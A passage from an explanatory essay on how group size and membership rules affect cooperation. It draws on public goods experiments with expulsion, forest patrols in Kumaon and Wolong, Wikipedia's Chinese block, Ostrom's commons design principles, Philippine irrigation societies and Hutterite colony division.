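| Charness and Yang, main version | 25 | 64 | Expel, with a chance to return |
| Charness and Yang, second version | 25 | 40 | Expel, with a chance to return |
| Gürerk and colleagues | 40 | 52 | Fine |

Free-riders in Ehrhart and Keser's experiment also had a lot to lose, but other players had no way to take it from them. In the main version of Charness and Yang's experiment, players had more to lose as their group grew, so larger groups could threaten free-riders with a greater loss.

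People who were permanently expelled usually ended up in a group too small to gain from contributions. With an MPCR of 0.2, contributions raise a group's total earnings only if it has more than five members. Most expelled members soon contributed nothing and earned about 5 dollars per period, half of what they would have earned in the original group even if nobody contributed there.

Suppose that 12 people contribute all 10 of their dollars and four contribute 6 each. Average earnings are 29.8 dollars. If the 12 expel the four, the remaining members earn 24 each, the four earn 5 each, and the average falls to about 19. Everyone earns less, including the people who voted for expulsion. But a group without expulsion that contributes only 20% of its money earns 14.4 on average, so the threat of expulsion can still leave people better off. In the experiment, average earnings, including those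 of expelled people, were higher in all 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four without it.

The membership rule that is best for cooperators may not be best for everyone. In an experiment by Putterman (2004), total earnings were higher when less cooperative people played alongside people willing to punish free-riders than when cooperators kept to themselves. Only people who retaliated against cooperators were better left out. Punishers can raise the contributions of people who would otherwise free-ride, but not if cooperators shut those people out. Guido and colleagues similarly note that free-riders never learn to cooperate when groups sort themselves with costly signals.

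Like opting out, all of these rules work only if outsiders don't benefit from the good. The results of Gürerk and colleagues' experiment also depended on this, although participants couldn't refuse anyone entry to a group. If the group without punishment had shared in the other group's contributions, free-riders could have stayed in it and benefited from the good without risking a fine.

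## What do villages, commons and online communities show?

Laboratory groups usually last an hour or two, but some villages have shared a pasture or canal for centuries. Field studies can therefore show whether cooperation survives among people who know one another and depend on the shared resource for their living. They provide weaker evidence about causes, because researchers rarely decide how big a village is or whom it admits. The most useful studies of group size are those in which someone other than the members set or changed the number of people.

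Much of this evidence concerns common-pool resources such as forests, pastures and fisheries, where one person's use leaves less for others and keeping people out is costly. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that the users of such a resource would ruin it. Many analysts concluded that outside authorities had to impose rules, a view that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes and disputes in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*.

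### Paying for a forest guard

In the Kumaon hills of northern India, elected village councils manage community forests and pay guards to catch people who take more than their share. Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal compared 28 of these councils in *Group Size and Collective Action* (2001). According to Detemple and Kosfeld's summary, the councils with about 60 to 80 households did best.

Agrawal and Goyal's explanation is that small and large villages face different problems. A village can't hire a fraction of a guard to protect its forest, and a small village may be unable to afford a whole one. In a large village, it is harder to stop people from using the forest without paying. Suppose that a guard costs 420 rupees a month, that each household owes 10 rupees, and that the share of households that pay falls by half a percentage point with every household in the village.

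| Households | Share that pay | Rupees collected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 180 |
| 60 | 70% | 420 |
| 100 | 50% | 500 |
| 140 | 30% | 420 |
| 180 | 10% | 180 |

Only villages with 60 to 140 households can pay the guard. If the guard cost 480 rupees, the range would shrink to 80 to 120 households, and at 510 rupees no village could pay. The best size in such a model depends on the price of a guard and on how quickly people stop paying, so there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

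The evidence for a peak in Kumaon is also thin. In *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013) object that it came from plotting collective action against group size without controlling for other differences between the villages.

Binding agreements almost never formed among the eight or 12 students in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment, yet villages with 60 or more households run a forest together. Kumaon's councils have an advantage over the students because they don't need everyone's consent. State rules recognise the councils, which can fine even households that opposed them.

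### Forest patrols among the pandas

Yang and colleagues had better evidence because officials had set the group sizes. In 2001, the Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan began paying local households to guard parcels of forest against illegal logging. The reserve assigned each parcel to between one and 16 households, which could choose neither the parcel nor their partners. If inspectors found illegal logging, every household in the group lost part of its payment unless the group had reported the culprit. A household could therefore free-ride by staying at home while the others patrolled.

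Households patrolled most in groups of eight or nine, spending about 9.2 working days a year each. Forest cover grew most on parcels with nine households, by 15.8% between 2001 and 2007. The fitted curve implies that forest cover grew at every group size, including by roughly 9% on parcels with one household and 11% on parcels with 16.

Yang and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects of group size. From a survey of 113 households, they estimate that each additional group member raised the probability of free-riding by 15% but also raised enforcement within the group by 10%, apparently because shirkers in larger groups had more relationships to lose. Moving from weak to strong enforcement cut free-riding by 52%.

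These estimates alone do not produce a peak. Multiplying the 10% by the 52% gives about 5%, so stricter enforcement offset only a little over a third of the extra free-riding. Together, the two effects would make free-riding rise steadily with group size, which cannot explain why a household in a group of eight patrolled more than one working alone. Something else, perhaps their neighbours' company or disapproval, must have made the active households work harder.

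The assignment was not random either. Larger groups received more distant parcels and slightly higher payments, although Yang and colleagues found that neither factor could account for the curve. They also left out a parcel where tourism development had changed much of the land. That was sensible, since patrols could hardly have prevented the development, but the parcel had nine households, the group size that did best. The evidence on patrolling is stronger than the evidence for the forest peak, which only just passes the usual 5% test, so a few parcels could change the forest result.

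In Wolong, ties to local leaders influenced patrolling more than group size did. Households with strong ties spent 54% less time on patrol than those with weak ties. Yang and colleagues, who had worked in the reserve for years, think that a well-connected family's reputation kept loggers away and made patrols less necessary. A researcher who counted only patrol hours would have mistaken some of these families for free-riders.

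### Size as a result of success

A clear link between group size and success can mislead when researchers did not assign people to groups. Amy Poteete and Elinor Ostrom (2004) warn in *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action* that size may be "as much an indicator of institutional success as a precondition" for it.

Suppose 15 villages start with 70 households each, and size has no effect on cooperation. Five manage their forests well and stay at 70. Another five let their forests decline, and families leave until each village has 40 households. The last five fail to keep outsiders away, and each grows to 120 households while its forest shrinks. A researcher who arrived 20 years later would find that every medium-sized village had succeeded and every small or large one had failed.

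This problem affects Kumaon, where families could come and go, much more than Wolong, where officials fixed the groups. It may also help explain why field results differ. Capraro and Barcelo report that groups of intermediate size did best in most field studies. But Yang and colleagues cite studies in which larger groups did better, including a later one by Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre of community forests in the Indian Himalaya, and others in which size made no significant difference, including studies of forests in Nepal and Ethiopia. The best size also differed greatly between the studies that found one. It was nine households in Wolong and 60 to 80 in Kumaon.

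### When the audience disappears

Unlike a forest, an online encyclopaedia is a non-rival good. In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked access to Chinese-language Wikipedia from the mainland. Contributors in places such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore could still edit, but they lost much of their audience. *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) found that these contributors reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average.

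Zhang and Zhu argue that contributors enjoy social benefits, such as recognition, that grow with the number of people in the group. The contributors who seemed to value these benefits most also cut back the most when the group shrank. If people contribute less when they can leave the work to others, the remaining contributors should have kept up their work or increased it, since they had fewer people to rely on.

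The study provides strong causal evidence because the remaining contributors did not choose the block or cause it by how much they had contributed. It is less clear which effect of the block mattered. The mainland users lost to the block had been writers as well as readers, and much of the work on Wikipedia is correcting, extending or disputing what others have written. With fewer writers, even a contributor who doesn't care about being read has less to respond to.

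*Forum Size and Content Contribution per Person*, a field experiment on an online course, gives some support to this second explanation. The researchers varied the number of people in each discussion forum. Members of larger forums posted more on average but did not ask for help more often. The increase came from replies and other conversational posts, mostly by a subset of people who responded strongly to social activity.

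Members of a larger forum have more questions to answer. If everyone asks one question, each member sees 19 questions from others in a forum of 20 and 199 in a forum of 200. A member who answers one question in 50 would usually answer none in the small forum and about four in the large one. If everyone answers at that rate, each question would also receive about ten times as many answers in the large forum. Larger groups can therefore do more for each member without anyone becoming more generous, provided people can still find the questions they can answer.

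These results are consistent with the public goods games in which each player's return stays the same as the group grows. They are not evidence that a village could double the number of families using its forest without harm.

### Nine irrigation societies and one dam

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) compares commons that lasted for generations with others that failed or remained fragile, and identifies eight "design principles" of the lasting ones. Lasting commons have clear boundaries, and their rules on use and upkeep suit local conditions. Most users can take part in changing the rules. Monitors answer to the users, penalties start small and increase, and people can settle disputes cheaply. Governments accept the users' right to organise.

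The eighth principle, nested enterprises, applies only to resources that are parts of larger systems. Users of such a resource organise their activities, from taking water to settling disputes, in "multiple layers" (*Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*).

One of Ostrom's examples is a federation of nine *zanjeras*, or irrigation societies, in the northern Philippines. Each zanjera looks after its own canals, and together they maintain a dam about 100 metres long across the Bacarra-Vintar River. They build it from materials such as bamboo and banana leaves, and the river regularly washes it away. According to Robert Siy's fieldwork, which Ostrom cites, some 430 farmers owed the federation about 16,000 days of work in 1980, nearly 40 days each, and attendance averaged 94%.

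A zanjera's rules give its members similar interests. Members divide the land into several large sections, and each farmer has a plot in every section. When water runs short, they can leave a whole section dry and share the loss, which would otherwise fall entirely on the farmers furthest from the river. Some zanjeras pay their officials with the use of plots at the far end of the canal, so an official who fails to get water that far loses his own crop.

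The federation decides when the dam needs rebuilding and how much labour and material each zanjera must bring, and each zanjera finds the workers. The zanjeras average about 48 members, which is small enough for neighbours to notice who stayed at home. The federation needs to check only nine contributions instead of 430. This is close to Bendor and Mookherjee's combination of small units and a centre, except that the farmers run the centre themselves.

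The zanjeras also avoid the conflict seen in laboratory nested social dilemmas, where players often gave to their subgroup's good at the expense of everyone's. Those players could do well from the local good alone, but a farmer needs both the zanjera's canals and the shared dam to get water. Each zanjera therefore has a strong reason to help maintain the dam. It still has some reason to send fewer workers than it owes, but the others could respond by limiting its water.

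The case cannot show that nesting caused the high attendance. The farmers needed the dam so much that they might have worked hard under other arrangements, and Ostrom chose the zanjeras because they had lasted. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás, 2010) later examined 91 studies and found Ostrom's design principles well supported overall.

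Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, analysed combinations of the principles in 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. They found that rules suited to local conditions and a fair balance between what people contribute and what they take mattered for every type of resource, while the importance of other principles varied. Both reviews rely on published case studies by researchers who often knew how a commons had turned out before they described its rules, so they may have described some rules as clear partly because the outcome was good.

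In Wolong, some patrol groups divided into subgroups that took turns patrolling. This had no significant effect on how strictly the groups dealt with free-riders, though the survey was too small to rule out a moderate effect. These subgroups only divided up the work, unlike zanjeras, which have their own land, leaders and rules.

### Clear boundaries or free movement?

Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, seems to contradict Glance and Huberman, in whose model cooperation recovers because people can move.

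Ostrom draws on the anthropologist Robert Netting's research to describe how Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, set boundaries on the use of its commons. In 1483 residents formed an association to regulate the high pasture, the forests and the waste land. Outsiders who bought land in the village did not gain a right to the common pasture, because the existing members decided whom to admit. A 1517 rule barred citizens from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. An official who caught someone breaking this rule could keep half of the fine.

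Entry was therefore hard in Törbel, but people were free to leave, and many did over the centuries. Törbel resembles Glance and Huberman's model in this respect, since members in the model cooperated most when leaving a cluster was easy and moving into an existing one was hard. Both also fit the experiments in which members could vote on newcomers, where control over entry was most valuable when newcomers reduced everyone else's benefit.

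Suppose 25 households each graze four cows on a pasture that can feed 100, and each additional cow reduces every cow's milk by 1% of the original amount. If five more households bring four cows each, every cow gives 80% as much milk as before. The original households lose 20 cows' worth of milk and the newcomers gain only 16, so total output falls. A commons may therefore need a boundary even if all the newcomers are honest and hard-working. By contrast, five more readers of an encyclopaedia would not reduce what the other readers get from it.

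Open communities also limit participation where it does harm. Anyone can read Wikipedia and almost anyone can edit it, but administrators block people who repeatedly damage articles. Additional readers don't reduce what is available to others, but repairing damage uses up volunteers' limited time.

But Glance and Huberman's model also depends on members being able to break away and start a new unit, and a family that left Törbel could not take a share of the pasture with it. Its departure relieved the pressure on the land but did not create a second cooperative village. Breaking away is much easier when the good is non-rival. In 2002, contributors to Spanish-language Wikipedia who feared that the site would carry advertising copied its articles and started their own encyclopaedia. The original site kept all its articles, although contributors could not easily work on both encyclopaedias.

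Easy exit can also harm a commons. Restraint in using a forest brings benefits only after years, and people who expect to move away have less reason to wait. If a farmer has a one in ten chance of leaving each year and loses all rights on departure, next year's harvest is worth at most 0.9 as much to the farmer as this year's, and the harvest in ten years at most about 0.35 as much. In repeated games, this lower discount factor makes cooperation harder to sustain. A model in which people carry their cooperation from one group to the next leaves out this effect.

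Boundaries don't have to be rigid, either. Cox and colleagues found that some researchers considered Ostrom's first principle too strict and wanted boundaries to allow flexible arrangements between groups. Herders in dry regions, for example, may need a neighbour's pasture in a year when rain falls there but not on their own. They can ask permission and return the favour later, so the hosts still decide who grazes there. Baggio and colleagues found that clear rules on who belongs mattered most when the resource itself moved, as tuna do, while monitoring mattered more for forests and irrigation water. Users can watch what people take from a forest, but it is hard to tell who has caught too many fish on the open sea.

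### Colonies that divide

The Hutterites, Anabaptist Christians who live mainly on the North American prairies, keep a firm boundary around each colony and plan its division. Members of a colony farm together and own almost everything in common. Few outsiders join, so colonies grow mainly through births, and they usually divide once they have between 120 and 160 people. There were about 400 Hutterites in three colonies in the late 1870s, and there are now roughly 50,000 in more than 500.

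In the mid-twentieth century, the Hutterite population grew by about 4% a year, a rate at which a colony of 75 reaches 150 in about 18 years. Members prepare to split the colony well in advance by saving money, buying land and putting up buildings. As the sociologist John Hostetler describes in *Hutterite Society* (1974), the colony draws up two lists of families, balanced by age, sex and skills. Shortly before the move, a draw decides which list goes.

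When a Hutterite colony divides, the draw gives everyone a reason to contribute to both sites, since nobody knows in advance where they will live. It also prevents the most committed members from leaving together, whereas cooperators in laboratory experiments often moved away from free-riders. Hutterites divide colonies that still work, while the clusters in Glance and Huberman's model break up only after cooperation has failed. Colony division resembles the group splitting in Traulsen and Nowak's model, but it need not favour cooperative colonies unless they grow and divide faster than others.

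Free-riding may not be the main reason colonies divide at this size. A colony has a limited number of responsible jobs, such as managing the cattle or the machinery, and young men without one may become discontented or form factions around rival families. Because of these divisions, colonies rarely grow far beyond 160 people, so nobody can observe whether a colony of 300 would stop cooperating.

Israeli kibbutzim, which also traditionally shared property, often had several hundred members. Robin Dunbar and Richard Sosis (2018), in *Optimising human community sizes*, compared Hutterite colonies, kibbutzim and nineteenth-century American communes, and found that communities of about 50, 150 and 500 people were more common and lasted longer than those of other sizes. They had no explanation for why these sizes should work best. Poteete and Ostrom's warning applies here too, because a commune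 that is falling apart is unlikely to reach 500 members.
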